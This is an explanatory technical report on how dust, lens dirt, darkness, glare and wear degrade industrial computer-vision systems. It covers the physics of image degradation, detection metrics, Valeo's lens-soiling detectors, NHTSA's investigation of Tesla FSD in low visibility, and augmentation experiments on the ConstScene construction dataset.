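# Robustness of computer vision to degraded sensing conditions in industrial sites

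## What dirt, darkness, dust and wear do to a camera image and to the model that reads it

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. Construction firms, mines and factories use it to find people near machines, watch for unsafe work and identify faulty parts on a production line. Most systems are neural networks, programs that learn from example images instead of following hand-written rules. Developers often train them on clear images, but an industrial camera's images soon become less clear as dust hangs in front of it, mud dries on its cover, the light fades or the mount shakes. Degraded sensing means any condition of the camera, light, air or scene that removes or distorts information before the model receives the image.

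### Three kinds of system, and what their errors cost

Some cameras are mounted on moving machines. The driverless haul trucks that carry ore around surface mines combine cameras with radar and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light (Anti, Frimpong and Raza, 2026, *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence*). On machines with a driver, the camera covers the driver's blind spots. A missed detection can be fatal. Haul trucks accounted for 22.3% of equipment-related deaths at US mines between 1995 and 2005, according to a count cited in *The Future of Mine Safety* (Imam, Baïna and colleagues, 2023). A false alarm makes a truck brake unnecessarily. On a railway, a false alarm might only cause a delay, according to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025). But the same paper cites experiments in which false alarms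 damaged people's trust and performance more than misses did, though most of those experiments used difficult detection tasks. When both kinds of error were easy to spot, they reduced trust about equally.

Other cameras are fixed to a pole or a crane and watch a whole site, often for a supervisor. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that 1,034 construction workers died in the United States in 2024, 39% of them in transport and contact incidents, such as a vehicle striking a worker. If the camera misses a worker beside an excavator, nobody warns the worker. A supervisor can check one false alarm with a glance at a screen, but one who gets hundreds stops looking. Zhou tested two vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on 355 pairs of scenes with the same worker either near an excavator or well clear of it. One model called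 74% of the safe scenes hazardous, and the other called all of them hazardous. Dirt did not cause these errors. Both models registered where the worker stood, but the presence of a worker and an excavator together influenced their answers more. A site can therefore have a serious false-alarm problem even when the lens is clean, so a count of false alarms from a dusty site shows little about the effect of dust without a count from clean conditions for comparison.

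Inspection cameras monitor products on a line under lighting that the factory controls. A missed defect passes to the next stage and becomes more expensive. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) notes that a fault caught at weaving costs less than one caught after gluing, because the factory has put less work into the carpet. A false alarm scraps a good part or sends it to a human inspector. At Bosch, Krishnaraj and Chopade (2026), in *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion*, tested a system on 380 fuel injector needles. When a single detection in any view was enough to reject a needle, the system caught all 104 bad ones but also rejected 57.6% of the good ones. Rules about the size, location and number of permissible marks reduced these false rejections to 10.9% without letting a bad needle through.

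Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, rate a missed defect on a circuit board as far worse than a false alarm, so they aim to remove at least 40% of false alarms while missing no more than 1% of defects. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) notes that false alarms may instead be the more expensive error where a second inspection catches missed defects and rejected parts are scrapped.

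### From the scene to the pixel

Light from a lamp or the sun bounces off a worker or a part, crosses the air, passes through a protective cover and a lens, and lands on a sensor that turns it into numbers. Faults can occur at every step. *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, a catalogue that accompanies the NRTK software toolkit for simulating image damage, covers most of these faults.

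| Where the fault enters | Fault | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Darkness, hard shadows | Low contrast, visible noise |
| Scene | Reflections and glare | Bright patches that hide detail |
| Scene | A machine, pillar or load in the way | No information about what lies behind |
| Air | Dust, smoke, fog | Contrast that falls with distance |
| Cover and lens | Dirt, oil, water, scratches | Wide dim or bright patches; thick mud hides the view |
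| Lens | Loss of focus | Missing fine detail |
| Mount | Vibration | Smear within a frame, jitter between frames |
| Sensor | Noise, heat, saturation, defect pixels | Grain, clipped whites, fixed dots |
| Transmission | Compression errors, dropped frames | Smeared blocks, gaps in the video |

Airborne dust does two things at once. It removes part of the light coming from the object, and it scatters other light into the camera. The usual formula, which *USRNet* (2025) gives for haze, smoke and dust alike, is

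I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

J is the brightness a pixel would have in clean air, and I is the brightness the camera records. A is the atmospheric light, roughly the brightness of the dust cloud. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through. It decreases as the distance d or the scattering coefficient β increases, and β is larger for thicker dust.

If dust has β = 0.1 per metre, then t is exp(−1), or about 0.37, at 10 m and exp(−3), or about 0.05, at 30 m. *UniSER* (2025) gives the rule of thumb β ≈ 3.912/V, where V is visibility, so visibility in this dust is about 39 m. A person 30 m away is within that limit, but the camera gets only about a twentieth of the light it would get from them in clean air. If their clothing has a grey value of 50 and the ground just behind them 150, on a scale from 0 to 255, the difference is 100 grey levels in clean air,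 but 37 at 10 m and 5 at 30 m in the dust. The difference shrinks by the factor t because the A term adds the same amount to both values.

The formula assumes that the dust is even, but the plume behind a truck is uneven. For uneven dust, the sum of β along the line of sight replaces the product βd. A plume 5 m thick with β = 0.5 per metre lets through exp(−2.5), or about 8%, of the light, whether the worker stands just behind the plume or 20 m beyond it in clear air.

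Lens soiling is dirt, mud, dust, oil or water on a lens or its protective cover. A speck on the glass almost always appears as a wide, faint blur, because the camera is focused on a scene metres away and the glass is far out of focus. Each pixel collects light through a cone that covers a whole disc of the glass, and the discs of neighbouring pixels largely overlap, so one speck blocks a little of the light reaching many pixels. The fraction of light a pixel loses equals the share of the cone's cross-section that the speck fills, according to *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2008). The blur takes the shape of the aperture, the opening that admits light through the lens.

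Dirt is more visible when that opening is small. Photographers state the opening's size as an f-number, the focal length divided by the opening's diameter, so an 8 mm lens has an opening of 4 mm at f/2 and 0.5 mm at f/16. A speck 0.2 mm across fills (0.2/4)² = 0.25% of the wide cone at f/2, too little to notice, but (0.2/0.5)² = 16% of the narrow cone at f/16. Closing the aperture in bright sun, or to keep more of the scene in focus, therefore turns invisible dirt into small dark blots.

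Dirt can also brighten an image. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, put both effects in one equation:

I = I₀·(α∗k) + I_α∗k.

Here I₀ is the clean image, α is the fraction of light that the dirt lets through at each point, I_α is the stray light that the dirt scatters towards the sensor, and k is the blur that arises because the dirt is out of focus. The asterisk means that k blurs the pattern written before it. The stray light comes from everything in front of the lens, including things outside the picture, so a low sun beyond the edge of the frame can make a thin film of dust spread a bright haze over the image. Where α∗k is above zero, some fine detail of the scene survives, and software can correct the dimming by dividing by α∗k. The division also amplifies noise, tenfold where only a tenth of the light got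 through. Where thick mud brings α∗k to zero, the camera records nothing about the scene, and a program that fills the gap is guessing from the surrounding pixels.

Darkness lowers an image's signal-to-noise ratio because each pixel collects fewer photons. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N of them on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore N/√N = √N, which is 100 for 10,000 photons and 10 for 100 photons.

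In an ideal camera, the signal-to-noise ratio is the square root of the number of photons. The European Machine Vision Association's Standard 1288 (EMVA, 2021) also includes the camera's own noise, which dominates in very low light and makes the ratio fall in proportion to the light. For a sensor that converts 60% of photons into electrons and has a noise of 5 electrons in the dark, the ratio is about 6.5 instead of 10 at 100 photons. At 10 photons it is about 1.1 instead of 3.2, so signal and noise are nearly equal. Heat makes this worse because it releases extra electrons in the sensor, which are measured as if they came from light.

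A longer exposure collects more light, but anything that moves during the exposure blurs. A truck travelling at 10 metres per second covers 20 cm in a 20-millisecond exposure. If the camera is bolted to an engine frame, vibration blurs the image even when the scene is still. Vibration can also loosen the lens and gradually put it out of focus, which removes fine detail too.

Too much light also degrades an image. A pixel that has reached its maximum value can't record any more light, so a headlamp appears as a flat white disc. Some of the lamp's light also scatters inside the lens and camera body and lowers contrast across the whole picture, an effect that *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2007) measures for several cameras. If a worker in shadow has a value of 20 and the wall behind has a value of 10, adding 100 grey levels of glare raises the values to 120 and 110, so the worker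 is only about 9% brighter than the wall instead of twice as bright.

Reflections can do this kind of damage even on a clean production line. On the polished Bosch needles, the model found only 37% of the marked defects in single images, partly because reflections hide scratches at some angles. The system photographs each needle at 18 angles, so a scratch hidden in one view may be visible in another.

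### Wear of the camera, wear of the things it films

As cameras wear, their covers get scratched, pixels fail and mounts work loose. Scratches bend light as well as block it, and occasionally produce flare. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Image Artifacts From Scratched Lens Protectors*, identify this flare as one reason scratch marks are hard to remove from images. They studied protectors from mobile devices, but a plastic window on an excavator camera can be damaged in the same way.

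The objects in front of the camera wear too. Safety vests fade, conveyor belts fray, and tools leave different marks on metal as they blunt. Even when the image is flawless, a model trained on orange vests fails on one that has turned grey. Wiping or replacing the cover fixes a dirty or worn camera, but a faded vest calls for new training images or a new vest. Camera problems and object wear are often easy to tell apart when something moves, because a scratch on the cover stays at the same place in the frame while a worn patch on a belt travels with the belt.

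### Why the model can be wrong and sure of it

An image classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the raw scores becomes 88% confidence, and a gap of 6 becomes 99.8%. These percentages only compare the classes with one another and do not measure whether the image resembles anything in the training set, so the classifier still picks a class for a frame full of brown mud, sometimes with high confidence.

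Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost inevitably give confident answers on inputs far enough from their training data. These networks pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, so their scores change in straight lines once the input is that far away. The gap between two scores then usually keeps growing, and the confidence approaches 100%. The result shows that ordinary training includes nothing to prevent a confident answer on a muddy frame, but because pixel values have an upper limit, it does not prove that any particular frame will get one.

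Networks also make errors because of the cues they rely on. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes much of this problem to fine texture, which changes easily from one set of conditions to another, so a network that has learned to recognise vehicles partly by such texture can be confidently wrong when noise alters it. Sensor noise adds fine texture, and dust and blur remove it.

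A detector is calibrated when its scores match its success rate, so that detections with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that under new conditions a detector may become overconfident or give low scores to correct detections. On an industrial site, the low scores are probably more dangerous. Detectors drop every candidate below a set threshold, so if dust lowers a worker's score from 0.8 to below the threshold, the detector doesn't report the worker. A mud-covered lens then produces the same empty list of detections as an empty haul road, which is why some vehicles carry a separate program that checks the lens for dirt.

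### Terms for the causes

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it processes in use. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) lists biased samples and conditions that change over time among the sources of this shift. A detector trained on city streets and then installed in a quarry is subject to distribution shift even in bright, clean conditions.

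Image corruption is real or simulated damage, such as noise, blur or fog, that nobody designed to fool a model. It usually causes a distribution shift, unless the training images had the same damage. Standard tests apply simulated corruptions to well-known photo collections, and models with high accuracy on the clean photos can lose much of it on the corrupted ones, as *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) describes.

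An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or scene designed to make a particular model err, such as a faint pattern computed pixel by pixel or a printed sticker on a machine. Nobody designs mud to fool a model, but some theorists trace errors under random noise and errors under adversarial perturbations to the same weakness in the model.

### How researchers score the damage

Most object detection scores start from the overlap between the area the model marks and the area the object fills. Suppose a worker fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels and the model marks a square of the same size 5 pixels to the right. The two squares share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 50/150, or 0.33. With an error of only 2 pixels, it would be 80/120, or 0.67.

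For models that assign every pixel to a class, mIoU (mean intersection over union) averages this figure across the classes. If the worker class scores 0.33, excavators 0.80 and ground 0.97, the mIoU is a respectable 0.70, which hides the poor result for workers, the only class that can get hurt.

Detectors draw boxes, and a box commonly counts as a hit if its IoU is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. In the single-image test at Bosch, the model made 501 correct detections and 440 false ones and missed 846 defects, so its precision was 501/941, or 53%, and its recall was 501/1,347, or 37%. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises precision across all levels of recall in one number, and mAP is the mean AP over the classes.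 Some authors count hits only at an IoU of 0.5 and others also average over stricter IoU limits, so AP figures from different papers may not be comparable.

Factories often use anomaly detection, which finds defects with a model trained only or almost only on defect-free examples. The usual metric is AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random defective example above a random good one. If two defective parts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good parts score 0.5 and 0.1, the defective part scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

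AU-PRO measures how well the model locates defects. It is based on the fraction of each true defect region that the model marks, averaged over the regions. This average is computed at many thresholds, up to a set false positive rate among the good pixels. Every region counts equally, whatever its size. A model that covers a stain of 1,000 pixels completely and misses a scratch of 10 pixels has found 99% of the defective pixels, but its average over the two regions is 50%.

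AP, AUROC and AU-PRO summarize performance over a range of thresholds, but a working system has to pick one, so these metrics can hide how much its errors change with conditions. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used road images from clear days to set a detector's threshold so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night, with the same threshold, it missed 28 to 36%. A lower threshold brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

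## Noticing a dirty or blinded camera: evidence from road vehicles

Degradation detection checks whether a machine's sensors still work well enough to rely on. Without it, a machine can't tell a mud-covered lens from an empty haul road. Much of the public evidence about such checks comes from cars. Engineers at a car parts supplier have published their dirt detectors with error counts, and the US road safety agency is investigating crashes in which a car's check on its cameras seems to have failed or warned too late.

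### Finding dirt on the lens

Many cars have four wide-angle parking cameras that cover up to ten metres around the vehicle. They are mounted outside, where the tyres splash them with mud and water. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019), a paper mostly from the French supplier Valeo, distinguishes this soiling from bad weather because a car can remove it with a water jet or ultrasonic hardware, and because dried mud stays in one place in the picture. Soiling can also do more harm than weather, since thick mud blocks the camera completely.

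Opaque soiling hides whatever is behind it. Transparent soiling, such as a water drop, lets much of the scene through, and semi-transparent soiling lies in between. How much transparent soiling affects a network's output depends on the task. In one of Uřičář and colleagues' images, a network still finds a bus through a water drop but gets much of the road surface wrong in the same patch.

SoilingNet, an early Valeo detector from 2019, identified the kinds of soiling in an image. SoildNet, a smaller network for cars' limited computing power, divided the image into square tiles and labelled each one. A 1280 × 768 pixel image divided into 64 × 64 pixel tiles has 240 tiles (20 × 12). The labels give the rough position of the dirt, so the car can keep using the clean parts of the image and give less weight to the rest.

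Each tile's label was the class with the highest score, and the washer started when most tiles had a label other than "clean". *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tile that scores 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent. Its label is "clean", although the three kinds of dirt add up to 53%. If every tile had these scores, more than half the picture would be dirty and the washer would never start.

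An alternative is to estimate coverage, the fraction of a tile's pixels that belongs to each of the four classes. If mud hides 1,434 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 tile, the tile's opaque coverage is 35%. The network estimates these fractions directly, without tracing the outline of the dirt. This takes about a tenth of the running time of an equivalent program that labels every pixel, and the network can be trained on images where people have drawn only rough polygons around the smudges. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for each class, so a tile with 35% opaque coverage might be estimated at 25% or 45%, which is accurate enough for deciding when to wash a lens.

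The 4 × 4 grid of tiles that Das and colleagues tested may be too coarse for deciding whether to trust an image that appears empty. On an image of SoildNet's size, each tile would be as large as 15 of SoildNet's. A distant worker 20 pixels wide and 60 high would fill only 2% of such a tile, so the tile could be 95% clean and still hide the worker.

Das and colleagues also measured how accurately their network labelled tiles in images from all four cameras. It recognised 91% of clean tiles and 89% of opaque ones, but only 70% of semi-transparent and 58% of transparent tiles. Most errors on dirty tiles confused one kind of dirt with another, which hardly matters if the response is to wash the lens. Adding up the raw counts shows that the network labelled only 512 of 62,491 soiled tiles (0.8%) as clean, but 11,180 of 124,807 clean tiles (9%) as soiled.

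A third of the tiles in that test were dirty. Dirt is much rarer on an ordinary road, so a larger share of alarms there would be false. Suppose that one tile in 100 is dirty and the error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 tiles, the network finds 99 of the 100 dirty ones but also flags nearly 890 of the 9,900 clean ones, so nine alarms in ten are false. That is acceptable if an alarm only triggers a washer, since a needless squirt wastes little water, but not if it makes a truck brake. In a quarry where half the tiles are dirty, only about one alarm in twelve would be false at the same error rates.

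The network often raised false alarms by mistaking clouds for opaque soiling, because both are blurry and shapeless, and it made the same mistake with areas that the sun had overexposed. A glare alarm is an error if it triggers a lens washer, because washing doesn't fix overexposure. The same alarm is correct when used to check whether the camera is usable, even though the network has misidentified the cause.

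The network's error rates would probably also be higher on unfamiliar dirt. Das and colleagues took every 15th frame from short videos shot at 30 frames per second, so neighbouring images are half a second apart. When they varied the training images with flips, colour changes and noise, results on the validation images got worse. They suspect that the scenes were too alike, so a network could do well by memorising them.

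### What soiling costs the model behind the lens

Measuring the harm dirt does requires two pictures of the same scene, one clean and one dirty, but a car normally gets only one. Das and colleagues mention another team that solved this for water by filming with two lenses and dripping water on one. Uřičář and colleagues instead added the dirt by computer.

They started with a CycleGAN, which trains one network to turn clean pictures into dirty ones and another to turn dirty pictures into clean ones, and penalises the pair if a round trip doesn't return the original. A CycleGAN alters the whole picture, including parts where the lens should be clean. So a further network located the dirt in the output, and the team copied only that part onto the original image:

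Î = (1 − m)·I + m·I_s

The resulting image is Î = (1 − m)I + mI_s, where I is the clean image, I_s is the CycleGAN's dirty version, and the mask m ranges from 0 where the lens is clean to 1 where the dirt is opaque. The team blurred the mask to give smudges soft edges, as on a real lens. Near such an edge, where m is 0.25, a pixel with a brightness of 200 in the clean image and 40 in the dirty version becomes 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. The method suits mud better than water. Laypeople couldn't tell the results from photographs of real dirt, though experts sometimes could.

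With this method the team made 10,000 pairs of clean and soiled images from Valeo's fisheye cameras. They used 80% of the pairs to train two copies of DeepLabV3+, a standard network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. One copy was trained on the clean images and the other on the soiled ones. The team then ran a similar experiment on Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes.

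| Training images | Test images | mIoU, fisheye images | mIoU, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 56.6% | 38.1% |
| Clean | Soiled | 34.8% | 26.6% |
| Soiled | Clean | 52.1% | 35.5% |
| Soiled | Soiled | 48.2% | 38.0% |

On the fisheye images, the model trained on clean images scored 21.8 points lower when the images were soiled, a drop of more than a third. Compared with that model, the one trained on soiled images scored 13.4 points higher on soiled images and 4.5 points lower on clean ones. Uřičář and colleagues also report a 16.1% degradation for this model, which doesn't match the scores in their table.

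The recovery is somewhat suspect because the same generator produced the synthetic soiling in both the training and test images. The Cityscapes scores support this suspicion, since the model trained on soiled images scored 2.5 points higher on soiled pictures than on clean ones. Dirt can't add information about a street, so the model had probably adapted to this generator's smudges and might do worse on real mud.

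The second problem matters more for safety: the team trained the model to guess what the mud hid, using labels they had because they added the dirt afterwards. Such guesses often work for a road surface, which usually continues behind a smudge, but they are useless for a worker standing there. Uřičář and colleagues describe the guesses as less reliable than the clean baseline and sensitive to overfitting, which means fitting the training images too closely.

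One of their experiments did test on real dirt, but it measured how well a network detects soiling, not traffic. A network trained on 8,000 real soiled images scored 73.95% on 2,000 other real ones. Adding 8,000 generated images raised this to 91.71%. When the team instead doubled the training set with flipped and contrast-adjusted copies, the score stayed below 80%, so the larger number of images does not fully explain the gain. A network trained on generated images alone scored only 47.41%, which made them a poor replacement for real ones.

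### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and airborne dust

Valeo's systems detect material stuck to the lens. Low sun, fog and dust can blind a camera even when its lens is clean, and washing does not help in those cases. The most detailed official record of such failures concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only system that drives the car while a human driver supervises. When Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021, it also sent them a software update that added a degradation detection system.

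The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, opened its investigation on 17 October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

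Three weeks later, the agency sent Tesla its first questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). It limited the case to conditions that a car cannot clear for itself. A car can deal with ordinary rain using its wipers, darkness using its headlights, and some bright lights by changing the camera's exposure, but it cannot clear a dust cloud. The agency also suspected that drivers did not know they were responsible for judging whether conditions were suitable for FSD.

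On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this is historically the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall, and it typically takes up to 18 months. The upgrade is not a finding that the cars have a defect. By then, the case covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and NHTSA planned to examine six more incidents (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

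The alleged fault in 2024 was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, but in 2026 it was the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more such crashes, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

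The system may well have lost the vehicle and missed the degradation for the same reason. On a car with only cameras, a check on the cameras has to rely largely on the same images as the driving software. If haze hides a distant car against a smooth grey background, the image may look like an empty road to both programs. Radar could expose the error by detecting an object where the cameras show none.

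NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise a dust cloud or patch of fog after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much more time passes before FSD hands over control. Because these delays add up, a system can detect every dust cloud and still warn too late. If recognition took one second, the alert another half-second and the driver's reaction 1.5 seconds, a car at 30 metres per second would travel 90 metres before the driver did anything.

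A warning can also be too weak. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asked for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to respond. The agency also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections in poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether the changes had led to more missed detections. The washer involves a similar trade-off, but the stakes are higher here because a change that reduces needless warnings may also let the car enter a dust cloud without warning the driver.

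Tesla began to develop an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes that some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

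The company has said less in public, and did not immediately respond when Bloomberg News asked for comment in March 2026, according to TTNews, a transport trade paper. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the choice of cameras in private messages, which appear in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek disputes his claim that no such radar existed, since high-resolution radar is now widely available.

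During the first phase of its investigation, NHTSA received an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" from the company. The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the test records behind it. The document is not public. Electrek infers from the title that it shows radar detecting what cameras miss, which is plausible but a guess. NHTSA has also asked for tests of "direct photon counting", a camera technique that Tesla has promoted as a solution to glare.

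The published documents show that, in ordinary dust and sunlight, a system in mass use can lose its view of the road ahead without warning its driver. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate, however, because the documents omit how many miles FSD drove in glare, fog or dust. They also omit how often the check worked and a driver took over in time, since such an event leaves no crash report, and they do not compare FSD with human drivers in the same conditions.

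The investigation still appears to be open in December 2026. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but on 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 groups (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Those eight include the crash data, the "Radar Saves Us" material and the question about false alarms. No recall or closure seems to have followed. A Chinese motoring column of 5 December, 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, still describes the case as open, but an AI system wrote the article from public information, so it is weak evidence.

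### From the road to the site

Site machines are slower than cars, which gives a late warning more value. A vehicle's stopping distance is

d = vT + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, T the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. A car at 30 metres per second, with a delay of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s², needs 45 + 64 = 109 metres. Suppose that a loaded haul truck travels at 8 metres per second and manages only 2 m/s², but brakes automatically half a second after its camera check raises the alarm. It needs 4 + 16 = 20 metres. In dust with a scattering coefficient of 0.1 per metre, about 14% of an object's light gets through at 20 metres and practically none at 109. The truck's camera still has a faint picture to work with at the distance that matters. Speed is no help to someone who is standing two metres behind a reversing excavator.

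Relying on a human to notice when a camera is blinded works less well on industrial sites than on roads. A Tesla driver can, at least in principle, see through the windscreen that the sun is low or that dust is blowing across the road, although NHTSA worries that drivers stop looking. Tanya Topka, who heads its Office of Defects Investigation, warned Tesla in a 2025 email that a new function might encourage overreliance on FSD. An excavator driver has to rely on the camera for the blind spots. A driverless haul truck has nobody on board to warn, so its alarm has to go to the brakes or to a control room. However, a mine or a building firm can train its operators and order work to stop in thick dust, whereas Tesla leaves that judgement to each driver.

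A vehicle with a blinded camera can stop more safely on an industrial site than on a public road. A car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may be hit from behind, so its maker has good reason to avoid false alarms. A haul truck that stops on a private road loses production and perhaps blocks the trucks behind it, but the site controls that traffic and can stop it too. The truck's owner can therefore set a more sensitive threshold for detecting a blinded camera than a carmaker could. When a fixed camera on a crane is blinded, stopping is not an option, so the system can only alert someone.

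Dirt detectors would need new training to work on a site. Valeo's network was trained on images of roads and skies and still confused clouds with mud, so brown stockpiles, wet concrete and drifting dust would probably confuse it more. On a moving vehicle, dirt can be recognised because it stays still in the frame while the scene moves, but buildings also stay still in the view of a camera on a pole. A fixed camera's images could instead be compared with one taken from the same spot on a clear day, though the view on a construction site changes every week. Either way, the training images have to come from sites, and ConstScene is one attempt to collect them on construction sites.

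## Training on degraded construction images: ConstScene and UIA-YOLOv5

The most direct way to prepare a model for dirt, dust and darkness is to train it on images that contain them. Such images are scarce because few people photograph building sites in these conditions, and even fewer label the photographs. Researchers therefore make most degraded images from clear ones by data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images so that the model learns to tolerate the alterations. Each copy keeps its original's labels, so if the model recognises a wheel loader in the clear image but misses it in a blurred copy, that counts as an error. Training then shifts the model towards features that survive the blur, such as the machine's outline.

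### ConstScene

In *ConstScene*, Salimi, Loni and colleagues (2023) published 3,470 images from construction sites. The team is from Mälardalen University in Sweden and Volvo Construction Equipment, which wants the images for self-driving machines. Each pixel is labelled as one of seven classes: wheel loader, car, crusher, human, pile, road or background. The images show sun, rain, fog, dust and poor light, and the team took some through a lens with real dirt on it. A follow-up by Mohammadi, Salimi and colleagues, *Enhancing Object Detection for Autonomous Machines in Private Construction Sites*, lists 2,770 training images, of which 662 (about a quarter) are dirty-lens images and only 37 are dusty ones.

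Salimi and colleagues altered the training images in three ways:

- They blurred images by replacing each pixel with the average of 25 neighbouring pixels. If those pixels form a 5 × 5 square, a worker 20 pixels wide keeps a recognisable shape, while a distant one 4 pixels wide largely melts into the background.
- They added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, to 1% of the pixels. That is about 9,200 pixels in a 1280 × 720 image.
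- They cut out eight random regions to imitate mud on the lens, each with 3% of the image's size. If the 3% refers to area, the holes can remove up to 24% of the picture.

The augmented version has 6,240 images, which works out to one altered copy for each training image. The team left the test images unaltered and trained a smaller and a larger version of both the older U-Net and the newer SegFormer.

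| Model | mIoU, original training images | mIoU, with altered copies | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with ResNet18 | 51.93% | 55.76% | 3.83 |
| U-Net with ResNet50 | 55.48% | 67.07% | 11.59 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 46.96% | 64.84% | 17.88 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 82.27% | 87.09% | 4.82 |

All four models improved, the small SegFormer most. Salimi and colleagues, who class bad weather as a kind of adversarial attack, take the gains as a sign that the models learned to handle the variation of real sites. But they give no separate score for dirty lenses, so the table doesn't show how much the artificial mud helped against real mud. A random split should have put about 80 dirty-lens images among the roughly 350 test images. However, Mohammadi and colleagues describe 348 unaltered test images, apparently the same ones, as captured in normal conditions. If that is right, the table doesn't measure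 performance on dirty lenses.

The table also gives no per-class scores, and anyone who wants to put the model on a machine needs the score for humans. A gain of 4.82 points in the average over seven classes is a total of about 34 points, which could all come from crushers and piles.

Part of the gain may come from the models training for longer on the augmented data. A network adjusts its weights after each batch of images, and the team used very large batches. SegFormer-B0 went through the training images 64 times in batches of 500, so it made roughly 350 adjustments with the original images and 700 with twice as many. Its training time rose from 3.7 to 7.5 hours. A few hundred adjustments is not many, and the model might well have improved with another 64 rounds on the original images alone. Longer training can't explain all of the results, though, because the U-Net with ResNet18 made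 the fewest adjustments and gained least. The ConstScene experiments did not check for this effect, as Uřičář and colleagues did by also training their dirt detector on ordinary flipped copies.

Another worry is that the team assigned images to training, validation and testing at random, although the camera recorded 15 frames per second. If the collection includes frames taken moments apart, many test images are nearly identical to training images, and a model can score well by memorizing them, as Das and colleagues suspected theirs did. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) found this problem, called data leakage, along with imprecise labels, in WoodScape, a collection for detecting dirt on car cameras. Leakage in ConstScene would raise every score in the table, so 87% could be a poor estimate of how SegFormer-B5 would do at a new quarry. Keeping all images from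 one site or one day on the same side of the split would remove most of the doubt.

### What real mud does to a trained model

Another image collection does have the missing dirty-lens score. In *CLP*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a plastic holder that fixes a glass plate in front of a smartphone camera, then dirtied the glass with mud, water droplets or steam. They photographed 300 scenes with the plate 0, 1, 3 and 5 cm from the lens. Because neither the scene nor the camera moved, they could label the picture taken without glass and reuse the labels for the dirty ones. The dirt is real, but most objects in the scenes are everyday things such as tables, cups and car parts.

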